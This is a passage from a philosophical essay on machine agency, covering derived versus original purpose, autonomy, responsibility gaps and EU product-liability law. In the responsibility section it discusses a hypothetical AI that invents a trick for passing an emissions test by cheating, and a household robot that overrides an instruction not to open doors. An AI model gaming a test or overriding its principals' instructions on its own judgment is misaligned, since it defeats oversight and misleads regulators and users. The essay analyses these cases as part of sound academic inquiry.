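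Critics might add that people wrote the function f, so the new goals are only an indirect form of the old ones. The same reasoning would count against human goals, because people did not choose the processes by which they change their minds either. A fairer test is what the revision is based on. In the example, it is based on a time limit and a standard of relevance that came with the task. The claim that an agent had a purpose of its own would be much stronger if it dropped the survey because it had found something it valued more, and that value had not been specified by the task or instilled by its training.

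The paper also argues that designers' intentions cannot fully explain what software is for, since users and organisations constantly find new uses for it. This is true, but the other sources of purpose it mentions also include people. When a family uses a spreadsheet to plan a wedding, for example, the new purpose comes from the family. The paper says that the mechanism it describes is not equivalent to the way an organism keeps itself viable, so Jaeger could accept nearly everything it says about how these systems work and still deny that their purposes are their own.

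### New means and new ends

Finding a new way to reach a goal is different from acquiring a new goal, and most of the evidence for the generalisation argument concerns the former. AlphaZero found moves that no person had taught it, but it made them to win, as its developers intended. The agents in the recent incidents formed surprising sub-goals while doing tasks that people had set.

In ARC-AGI-3, too, GPT-6 Astra got its general goal from the prompt, which told it to win. Nobody tells the player what counts as winning, so the model had to discover which state of the screen to bring about in each game. Similarly, a cook who has promised to make a guest's favourite dish has to find out what the dish is. This takes more than working out how to reach a known goal, and the cook may show great ingenuity, but the cook wanted to please the guest from the start.

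Success on the games cannot show that a machine has a new goal, because the scoring counts only completed levels and the number of moves. If a machine abandoned a game it was winning to investigate a corner of the screen that earned nothing, it would score badly, but its behavior would be better evidence of a new goal. Researchers would still have to check whether its training had rewarded exploration. If so, the developers would have supplied that goal too.

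## Whether having a designer rules out agency

If developers supply a machine's goals, by writing them down or by rewarding the machine, a critic may conclude that whatever it does is really the developers' doing. On this view the machine has only derived agency, as an extension of its designer's intentions. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) describes a version that directly opposes the generalisation argument, because it holds that a machine's agency is at most derived even if its behaviour sometimes surprises the designer. Samuel thought much the same about his draughts program's intentions.

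### The survivalist's robot

Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* supports this view with a story about Ted, a paranoid survivalist. Tired of guarding the door of his shack with a gun, Ted rigs up strings and pulleys that will fire it at anyone who opens the door. If the gun kills the postman, Ted is the one who belongs in a secure hospital. In a second version, Ted is a brilliant roboticist who builds an armed robot to patrol his yard. The robot shoots anyone whose face isn't on a stored list of friends. It adds people to the list when Ted opens the door and talks to them normally, so the postman is safe. When the postman falls ill, the robot kills his substitute, who isn't on the list.

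We would scrap the robot to prevent more deaths, not to punish it, just as we would take down the strings. According to the text, anything designed and programmed has only derived agency, and real agents need original agency. Surprising behavior makes no difference, because a complicated and adaptive design is still a design. A machine that learned from rewards derives its agency from whoever gave them, and a machine designed by another machine derives its agency from that machine's, which is itself derived.

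The story is convincing about moral responsibility, because asking whom to lock up is a way of asking whom to blame, but it is much less convincing about minimal agency. If Ted had trained a dog to attack strangers, Ted would be to blame, but the dog would still have done the biting. The robot may well not be a minimal agent when it shoots, since matching a face and firing is closer to what the strings do than to choosing an act for its effects. But that depends on how the robot works, and would be equally true if nobody had built it.

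"Derived" can also mean either that a machine's abilities come from its designer or that the designer selects each of its acts. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined an android of the second kind, whose programmer decides everything it does from moment to moment. The same text points out that such a programmer is really an operator, like someone steering a remote-controlled submarine, so the android's agency is the operator's. Ted's robot gets its abilities from him, but he does not select each of its acts. Only the second kind of dependence would leave the robot with no agency of its own, so critics need a further argument to get from the first kind to the second.

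### Baker's first-person argument

In a 1981 paper on why computers can't act, Lynne Rudder Baker argued that machines are not agents because they lack a first-person perspective. She held that an agent must be able to form intentions, and that forming intentions requires such a perspective.

Baker took the second premise from the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda, who held that intending to do something means thinking "I shall do it" and endorsing the thought. No name or description can replace the "I" in that thought. Oedipus, for example, can sensibly demand that somebody find the killer of Laius because he does not know that he is the killer.

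Baker supports the third premise by arguing that computers transform information according to rules, and that no amount of third-person information compels anyone to conclude "that's me". The passenger could learn the name, age and address of the person in 14C and still, if she were confused enough, not realize that she is that person. Baker concluded that computers cannot lie, make promises or have a will of their own.

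Berkich points out that this conclusion is about what machines can ever do, so Baker has to show that they necessarily lack a first-person perspective. His reconstruction therefore adds the premises that every machine is designed and programmed, that anything designed and programmed only applies rules to discrete inputs, and that nothing that only does this is self-conscious. He argues that Baker asks too much of intentions and has too narrow an idea of programming. He thinks it would be rash to answer her by claiming that some robot is self-conscious.

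Donald Davidson's version of the standard theory of action does not include a first-person perspective. Someone who closes the window because they want to be warm and believe that closing it will help has acted intentionally, without any thought about "I". Baker could reply that the belief is still about oneself, since it is the belief that *I* will get warm by closing the window. Berkich answers that a system can have a belief that is in fact about itself without thinking of itself as "I". He adds that even people do not usually meet Baker's requirement. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs a tree without first thinking "I shall climb this tree", and the tiger might catch him if he stopped to endorse that thought.

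Berkich compares Baker's idea of programming to a wind-up toy car, where whoever cuts the notches in a plastic disc determines the route. But a machine with sensors is more like a car that cuts its own notches when it meets an obstacle, and a machine that learns is like one that recuts them according to whether it is getting closer to its goal. His real-world example is the Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity*. Mission control chose where they should go, but the rovers mapped the ground and compared the obstacles and slopes on possible routes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and accepts that he needs more argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires at all.

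The rovers choose routes for their effects, so they are minimal agents for the same reason as the robot taxi. Berkich goes too far when he says that programs which evolve, or which other programs write, have no programmer in a real sense, because people still decide which programs survive. But he needs only the weaker claim that a machine can act on information that didn't come from its programmer, as the rovers do.

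Baker later weakened the requirement. She distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which requires a concept of oneself, from a rudimentary one, which infants and many animals have. A dog that buries a bone and digs it up again reasons from its own point of view, roughly "want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there", without needing to understand that it has one. Baker counted such creatures as minimal agents, meaning agents that do not reflect. She also denied that being made for a purpose makes artefacts an inferior kind of thing.

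Berkich suggests that this may allow machines minimal agency while reserving the robust perspective for persons. A rover plans from its own position on its map, much as the dog does, although whether a rover has any subjective experience is a separate question. Baker's original argument would have denied agency to the dog as well, so it was never a good test for the most basic grade of agency.

### A robot for the twenty-fifth century

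Daniel Dennett tried to show that people who dismiss a machine's purposes as derived would have to dismiss their own. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, begins with a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. Somebody moves it to Panama, where a quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa would have been a mistake. Once the machine's Panamanian owner has chosen it to detect quarter-balboas, accepting one is correct, although nothing inside the machine has changed. What counts as success for it depends entirely on the job people give it. Dennett's opponents agree about the drinks machine but insist that people are different.

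He asks you to suppose that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and that the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for more than 400 years. Your children will be long dead by then, and you can't count on your more distant descendants to care. Even in a well-chosen spot, a fixed capsule could not move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can look for energy and get out of danger.

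You will be unconscious throughout and unable to guide the robot, so you have to design it to make its own plans as circumstances change. If other people have had the same idea, it will meet other robots that need the same fuel, and it will have to work out when to cooperate with them. It will set itself subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century to achieve and some of which may be bad for you. Another robot might even persuade yours to give up its mission and serve a different one.

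The generalisation argument describes this situation, in which the builder cannot foresee what the robot will face and has deliberately left the decisions to it. On the view Dennett opposes, the robot still only seems to decide and plan, because its purposes come from its role as your protector.

Dennett replies that our own case is the same. In Richard Dawkins's picture, people and other organisms are "survival machines" for their genes. Genes can't react quickly to events, so natural selection produced bodies and brains that can. On this view, we exist to protect our genes, but we can learn to ignore that aim and choose others, as people do when they use contraception. If the robot's purposes are mere imitations because it was made to serve something else, then so are ours. Dennett prefers to say that the robot's purposes and ours are both real and derived.

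### Evolution intends nothing

A critic can reply that genes have no intentions to pass on. The sleeper wanted to reach 2401 and built that aim into the robot, but natural selection shaped the human brain without anyone intending it. So the robot got its purpose from someone who already had one, while our purposes began with living things like us.

Dennett raises this difficulty himself. He answers that natural selection can favour something for a reason without representing that reason, which is why hearts are for pumping blood and not for making a sound. He thinks there is no stable halfway position, because anyone who says that eyes are for seeing has accepted that a process without a mind can supply purposes, and our minds are among the products of that process.

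This answer shows that our purposes come from outside us, but their source still differs from that of the robot's purposes. Unlike natural selection, the sleeper has intentions and can be disappointed if the robot fails to fulfill them. A critic who holds that a purpose is derived only if it comes from another agent's intention can therefore accept everything Dennett says about hearts and still treat the robot differently from us.

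But that position has an odd consequence. Suppose a robot exactly like the sleeper's turned up on a planet where machines had copied themselves for millions of years, with occasional errors and without anyone planning anything. On the critic's view, this robot would have original purposes and the sleeper's robot would not, although both would weigh the same dangers and flee from them for the same reasons. The difference in origin might affect whether a purpose is the robot's own, as Shea thinks, but it can't affect whether the robot is a minimal agent, because both robots choose what they do for its effects.

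Fred Dretske gave Dennett a different reply in a letter that Dennett quotes. He said that people could create a machine that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. The robot's states would get their meaning from what it learned in its first days or years of service, however well its engineers had anticipated its surroundings. Dretske later took a stricter view of machines, stating that nothing artificial can be a product of learning.

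Dennett objects that the same reasoning would apply to what a species "learns" by natural selection. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. It hasn't learned to do this and surely has no idea why it does, but there is a reason, because the other chicks would compete with it for food. He argues that if trial and error during one life can give a state a meaning, trial and error over thousands of generations should be able to as well. He seems right about the state's function, but that would not make the chick an agent if it would keep pushing no matter what effect this had.

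### Designing a person to do one thing

Critics of machine agency can also draw on the debate about free will, which includes examples of designed agents. Most of these examples are set in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think that people in such a universe could still act freely and deserve blame, and incompatibilists deny it.

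In an example by Alfred Mele, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of the universe and all its laws, so she can work out exactly what any fertilised egg will become. She makes one in a woman, and it grows into a man called Ernie. Ernie is sane and self-controlled, and no one coerces him. Thirty years later, after careful thought, he judges that a certain action is best and does it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

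In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer quotes the argument Mele builds on this story. The first premise is that Ernie is not free or morally responsible, because of how Diana made him. The second is that there is no significant difference between how his egg came to exist and how any egg does in a deterministic universe. The conclusion is that determinism rules out freedom and responsibility for everybody. Mele does not endorse the argument, because he is undecided about the first premise. He later weakened the conclusion after a criticism, developed in *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015), that the premises might show that nobody in a deterministic universe is free, but not that determinism is the reason.

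Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion through four cases, which De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out in a survey of the debate. In each, Professor Plum reasons selfishly and decides to kill White:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to reason, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to produce the decision.
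2. They programmed him at the start of his life to reason in this way.
3. He grew up in a selfish society that trained him to.
4. He grew up normally in a deterministic universe.

Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum in the first case. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, so we should excuse Plum in the fourth case too.

The second case and Ernie's most resemble a machine that acts without further help once its developers release it. Hakli and Mäkela draw this parallel explicitly in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They argue that having been engineered would undermine a robot's autonomy, or self-government, and therefore its responsibility, even if it had every capacity that moral agency usually requires. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) defends the same conclusion. Gudmunsen (2025) disagrees in *Designing responsible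 agents*, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility.

All of these arguments are about responsibility, meaning whether Ernie deserves credit or blame. He still deliberates and acts on his judgement, so even if the arguments succeed, they don't show that he lacks minimal agency. Buckareff is one exception. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that people under direct manipulation do not exercise intentional agency. This fits Plum in the first case and Wolf's android, because somebody else intervenes while they are deciding. Buckareff does not extend the claim to ordinary deterministic causes, and it would be hard to extend it to designers who finished their work long before the machine did anything.

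### How compatibilists answer

Compatibilists can say that Ernie is responsible. Fischer starts with a couple, John and Mary, whose contraception fails. Thirty years later, their son Ernie performs some act. Whether they wanted a child clearly doesn't affect his responsibility for it. Fischer then gives the parents more and more specific wishes, until they intend the exact act Ernie will perform, and finds no point at which this would excuse him. If the parents' intentions are irrelevant, Diana's should be too. In another version, a random-number generator decides whether a robot with no aims will implant the egg in Mary. Replacing the robot with Diana changes nothing about Ernie or his later life.

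Fischer doesn't claim that this proves compatibilism. Someone who begins with Diana will probably excuse Ernie, while someone who begins with John and Mary probably won't, and the stories give no reason to begin with one rather than the other. Michael McKenna similarly argues that an open-minded person should be undecided about the normal Plum of the fourth case and, if the cases really do not differ, about Plum in the earlier cases too.

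Other compatibilists excuse Ernie but deny that he is like the rest of us. Robyn Repko Waller thinks a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if somebody else effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about. Diana did both to Ernie, but nobody does either to an ordinary person. Marcela Herdova argues that Ernie is Diana's tool. Her signs that someone is a tool include that their maker ensures they perform certain acts, has a stake in those acts, and could have gotten different acts by wanting those instead.

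### What changes when nobody planned the act

Waller's view makes foresight important, because nobody can effectively intend an act they never thought of. The people who built GPT-6 Astra did not plan any of its moves in the games outside the public collection. They were more like the person in the capsule, who wants a result and leaves the choice of means to the robot, than like Diana, who planned one particular act. But OpenAI could well have intended its model to win unfamiliar games. On Waller's view, that intention might reduce the credit the model deserves for winning, but not for the moves that won, if it can deserve any credit at all.

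Eric Christian Barnes's account is even closer to the generalisation argument. He holds that a person is fully free only if they could have acted, had things gone slightly differently, in a way that no one in their community had communicated to them. AlphaZero seems to meet this condition because it plays novel moves. But Barnes offers it only as a necessary condition, so meeting it does not make AlphaZero free.

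De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, give the best reason to doubt that lack of foresight changes much. They start from another of Mele's characters, Sally, who is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with a murderer's so that she will kill her neighbour George, and the next day she does. They then add a second neighbour, Henry, who sees Sally disposing of the body, so she kills him too. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw Henry's death. In another variation, the psychologists go to the wrong address and operate on Sally by mistake. Most people who excuse Sally for the planned murder will also excuse her for the unplanned ones. They may even excuse Natalie, another kind woman, whose values change in the same way because of an electromagnetic storm.

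But Sally had values of her own, which the psychologists overrode. A machine trained from random weights has no earlier values to override, so Ernie is the better comparison. Without her foresight and her plan, Diana is a woman who has a baby without knowing what he will do, and we have no special reason to excuse him. So a designer's lack of foresight seems to matter when they make a new agent, but very little when they alter an existing one. Developers who retrain a finished model toward different goals may be closer to Sally's psychologists, if the model had anything that counts as values.

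In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) tested which parts of manipulation make people excuse its victims. In one of their six stories, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, so he knocks over a table and kills a man. Across seven experiments, they varied what the first person in each story foresaw and intended, and how that person influenced the second.

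Ratings of the second person's responsibility did not clearly change when the first person merely foresaw what would happen, but they fell when the first person intended it. Where the second person meant to cause the death, however, the average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only if the first person had bypassed the second's normal thinking, as the drug does. These are ordinary people's reactions to stories about human beings, so they can't settle what responsibility requires. They do suggest that it is a mistake to emphasise that nobody foresaw the act, because it matters more whether anyone intended it and whether it came from the agent's own thinking.

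### Control, luck and the machine's part

Developers can also have much control over a machine without foreseeing what it will do. Gideon Yaffe imagines a ruler who keeps a child in a dark room for years to make him docile, and another child who becomes equally docile through misfortune. Yaffe thinks that only the first child is less free, because the ruler monitors how he is turning out and would intervene if he became less docile. The ruler can do this without predicting anything the child will later do.

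Training resembles this much more than it resembles Diana's calculation. Developers can test a model and retrain it if they dislike the result, so they control the pattern of its responses rather than its individual acts. Parents and teachers also correct children, but they cannot do it nearly as thoroughly, and a child can argue back. The developers' control is a better reason to doubt that trained machines govern themselves than the claim that somebody planned their acts.

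Critics can say that luck determines what the developers do not control. Random starting weights, which the model did not choose, helped determine which network OpenAI got. Natalie's transformation also involved no manipulator, and that does not seem to make her responsible. So a machine does not deserve credit for an act merely because its designers did not choose it.

Every human life involves the same kind of luck, since nobody chooses their genes or early upbringing. If such luck rules out moral responsibility, then people aren't morally responsible either, as some philosophers believe. If it doesn't, a responsible agent must have something besides a fortunate origin, such as the ability to examine the values it started with, and one would have to check whether the machine has anything like that.

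Having a designer does not rule out minimal agency. Training and chance explain why GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of a game, but to explain why it took one path through the maze rather than another, we also need its prediction of where the patrols would be.

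## What kinds of autonomy and responsibility follow

A machine can be a minimal agent and still depend on people in many ways. Imagine a household robot that cleans floors and tidies up. While the family is away, a pipe bursts in the kitchen. The robot's makers never thought about floods, but the robot closes the valve under the sink and lifts the rug onto the table. Most of us would say it acted autonomously. That could mean at least four things, and the robot's success is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

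### Four kinds of autonomy

Engineers often call a machine autonomous if it works without human intervention. *Agents Situated in Environments*, part of an AI textbook, uses the word this way for agents that act in the world, and calls an agent semi-autonomous if it has a person in the loop. The robot was autonomous in this sense, but we know that from the family's absence, not from how well the robot did. It would have been just as autonomous if it had mopped all night in vain. A float valve that shuts off the water when the level rises also works without intervention. And a robot could handle a flood perfectly without being autonomous, if a technician were steering it by remote control.

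In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of another textbook, Russell and Norvig write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts, meaning what it takes in through its sensors. Their example of this lack is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and then pulls the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches away during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even when this happens dozens of times. It cannot learn that its inborn plan is failing. A robot that went on mopping while the water kept coming would be like the wasp, but it would be relying on its own percepts if it saw that mopping made no difference and went to look for the leak.

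Success in new situations is better evidence for this kind of autonomy than for the others, because designers who never thought of floods cannot have programmed the robot's response to them. They may still have given it a general rule, such as closing the nearest valve whenever an appliance malfunctions. To check, we could disconnect the valve under the sink and see whether the robot looks for another.

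Robots that run on language models are harder to classify. Such a robot may know about valves from plumbing guides in its training data, rather than from its designers or its own sensors. It is highly autonomous in this respect if we count the training data as part of its experience, but much less so if we count the data as something the designers put in. Russell and Norvig's definition is older than these models and does not settle the question. They do not recommend complete independence anyway, since a machine with no built-in knowledge would have to begin by acting at random.

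Autonomy can also mean setting one's own goals. Schreiber (2024), in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, separates operational autonomy, the ability to carry out predefined tasks without external control, from behavioural autonomy, which involves acting on intrinsic motivation, internal states or self-imposed goals. The robot's switch from cleaning to stopping a leak, like a win in ARC-AGI-3, is weak evidence that it has goals of its own, because a dry kitchen is very close to what its makers trained it to achieve.

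The most demanding kind of autonomy is self-government, which means acting on reasons that one endorses. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that craving. An addict who gives in acts on a desire but does not govern themselves. Gary Watson objected a few years later that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. He thought that self-government depends on what a person values. Other philosophers have added that endorsement does not count if somebody implanted it by manipulation. A machine whose developers trained it to approve of its own priorities may not meet this condition.

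Suppose the family has told the robot never to open the outside doors, but opening the back door would let the floodwater out. One robot might have a fixed priority for each instruction and follow whichever ranks higher. Another might judge whether the instruction should be followed in an emergency, and stand by its judgment. Both could open the door with the same result, so success does not show which kind of robot we have. A more informative test would be to give the robot a good objection afterwards and see whether it changes its priorities, and whether the change lasts in situations unlike the flood. This evidence would still be imperfect, because a robot could learn to give convincing reasons that played no part in what it did.

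### Dung's agency profile

A machine can have one of these kinds of autonomy and lack another, so a single score for "how much of an agent" it is would hide a great deal. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes each system by a profile with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: at the lowest level, ascribing goals to the system helps us to understand or predict it. At a higher level, the system calculates the value of its options from the outcomes it expects.
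- Autonomy: the system starts its own behaviour and, at a higher level, relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy: it affects the world without somebody else's help.
- Planning: it has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others, and it scores higher the further ahead it can plan.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough for this that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

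A chatbot that the family consults by phone during the flood might plan better than the robot, but a neighbour would have to close the valve, so the chatbot's efficacy is very low. On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some, so it may be that neither the robot nor the chatbot has more agency overall. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but score highly on everything else, which is a good reason not to add the scores up.

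Dung wants the profile to be neutral about origins, so that both evolved and designed systems can be agents. The profile is not entirely neutral, however, because Dung follows Butlin and counts planning only if the system has learned which steps are useful.

### Whether agency matters morally

Anyone who kicks the robot may wrong the family that owns it. They could also wrong the robot itself if it had moral status, meaning that it mattered morally for its own sake. According to Dung, the dominant view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences such as joy and pain. But several philosophers have become sympathetic to the idea that some form of agency is enough.

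Dung sketches an argument for this idea without committing to it. A being's interests matter morally if they matter to that being. When a being reflects on its interests and endorses them, it takes an attitude of care towards them, so they matter to it. This could be true even if it felt nothing. The reflective kind of agency at the top of Dung's intentionality dimension might therefore be enough to make a being's interests matter morally, though merely pursuing a goal would not be.

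Someone who thinks that sentience is also needed can reply that "care" is ambiguous here. Suppose the robot has examined and endorsed its aim of keeping the kitchen dry, but feels nothing. When the pipe bursts, the robot detects the flood and works to dry the kitchen. But since it feels nothing, it is hard to see how the flood could be bad *for the robot*. "Care" is then only a name for the way the robot ranks and reviews its aims. The word normally implies more, and the argument seems to get its moral force from that normal meaning.

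The philosopher David Chalmers imagines beings called Vulcans, who are conscious and have serious projects but never feel pleasure or pain. Killing one for convenience seems very wrong. If so, sentience in Dung's sense isn't necessary for moral status. But Vulcans are conscious, so the example doesn't show that agency without consciousness is enough for moral status. Dung considers it an open question whether a being could score highly on all five dimensions without being conscious.

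Closing a valve in a flood is evidence that the robot pursues goals, which Dung considers necessary for any moral status based on agency, but not that it endorses them or feels anything. On either view, then, closing the valve does not give the robot moral status.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the robot opens the back door and the water ruins the furniture in a neighbour's cellar. The neighbour wants to know who is to blame.

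Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that when machines learn, there may be nobody responsible for what they do. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they sufficiently control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The instructions for an ordinary machine describe what it will do, so a person who uses it as intended has control. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

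A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the dog on. Better engineering would not remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that we must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

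Contrary to this argument, a manufacturer can have some control over a machine without being able to predict its particular acts. The manufacturer cannot know which child the dog will hit, but it can know that a robot which tries out new ways of running among small children will probably hit one eventually, and it can limit the robot's speed. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out, as drunk drivers are. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings.

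Matthias may well be right that nobody is to blame for the remaining harm, which no reasonable test or precaution would have prevented. But blameless harm is not unique to learning machines. In his example, a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss.

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, argue against the responsibility gap in a different way, on the grounds that artefacts never produce results alone. A user, meaning whoever commissions the artefact, delegates a goal to a designer. The designer creates the artefact, which supplies the causal power needed to achieve the goal. Johnson and Verdicchio call this combination triadic agency. Their example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which software detected when a car was being tested and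 reduced its emissions only then. In normal driving, emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit. Managers set the goals, engineers wrote the software, and the software produced the misleading test results. In their view, all three were part of the agency behind the fraud, but only the people were responsible.

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI, tells it to get the car through the test cheaply, and learns only later that the AI has invented the same trick. This is close to the case in the generalisation argument, since no person thought of the trick. They answer that we should look further back, at the managers who delegated the task and the engineers who built the AI, and ask whether anyone considered that it might find an illegal solution or told it not to. They say that people made decisions somewhere along the chain, however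 long it becomes.

The weakest part of their case is the claim that software has only the kind of agency an alarm clock has, because intentions are not computational. They admit to having no decisive evidence for this, and their two categories leave no room for a minimal agent without human-like intentions. But their conclusion about responsibility does not depend on this claim. They see responsibility as a way of motivating people, so they place it with those who can make bad outcomes less likely. Blaming a careless company for the flooded cellar might make the next robot safer, but blaming the robot would not.

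Matthias could reply that blaming people for what they could not control is unjust, however useful it may be. That is a fair point about blame, but it does not apply to managers who could have asked an obvious question and did not.

None of this makes the machine responsible. If the company has less control over the robot than we thought, we have a reason to blame the company less, but that blame need not pass to anyone else. If an engineer added a random-number generator that occasionally decided whether the robot opened a door, the robot would be harder to predict and the engineer would have less control over each act, but the robot would be no more blameworthy. To be responsible, it would need abilities of its own, such as understanding that neighbours have cellars and that ruining their furniture is wrong, and being unpredictable is not evidence that it has them.

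### How the law deals with unexpected behaviour

Courts have to decide who pays for the furniture even if philosophers never agree about agency. European law manages this by asking different questions.

The EU's AI Act regulates only what it defines as AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), that definition has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers machine-based systems that operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Autonomy here means some independence from human involvement and intervention, and the threshold is low. A system that needs a person to enter the input can still qualify, as long as nobody specified the exact output. A pocket calculator seems to meet this threshold, but the Act excludes it because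 the definition does not cover systems that only execute rules written by people.

The definition adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may go on learning while people use it. The Commission stresses the word "may", so a robot that stopped learning when it left the factory can still be an AI system. A system's objectives can also be implicit, meaning that nobody stated them but we can work them out from its behaviour. They may come from its training data or from its interaction with its surroundings. The Act does not specify whose goals these are. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

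Compensation falls under a separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) describes it as the main route to redress for consumers harmed by AI, since the Commission shelved a directive on AI liability. The Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. About a third of them had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

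The new directive counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects even if nobody was careless. The neighbour would have to prove the damage, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If the defect would be excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the robot is technically complex, it can be enough for the neighbour to show that a defect is likely. The court must then presume a defect, though the company can rebut this.

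The company might answer that the robot only began opening doors months after the sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software the company still controls, for example because it can send the robot updates. The company could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the company itself knew. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product. The directive therefore leaves some room for Matthias's point about foresight, but much less than he thought fairness required.

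Foresight also matters in the rules on products that change. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, but if continuous learning substantially modifies the product, the law treats it as newly placed on the market and the ten years start again. Where safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. A robot that learned something its maker never anticipated could therefore prolong the maker's liability.

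Only people and organisations can be liable under the directive, and the robot is the product. This does not rule out that the robot is an agent. Many legal systems make employers pay for damage that their employees cause at work, even though the employees are agents.
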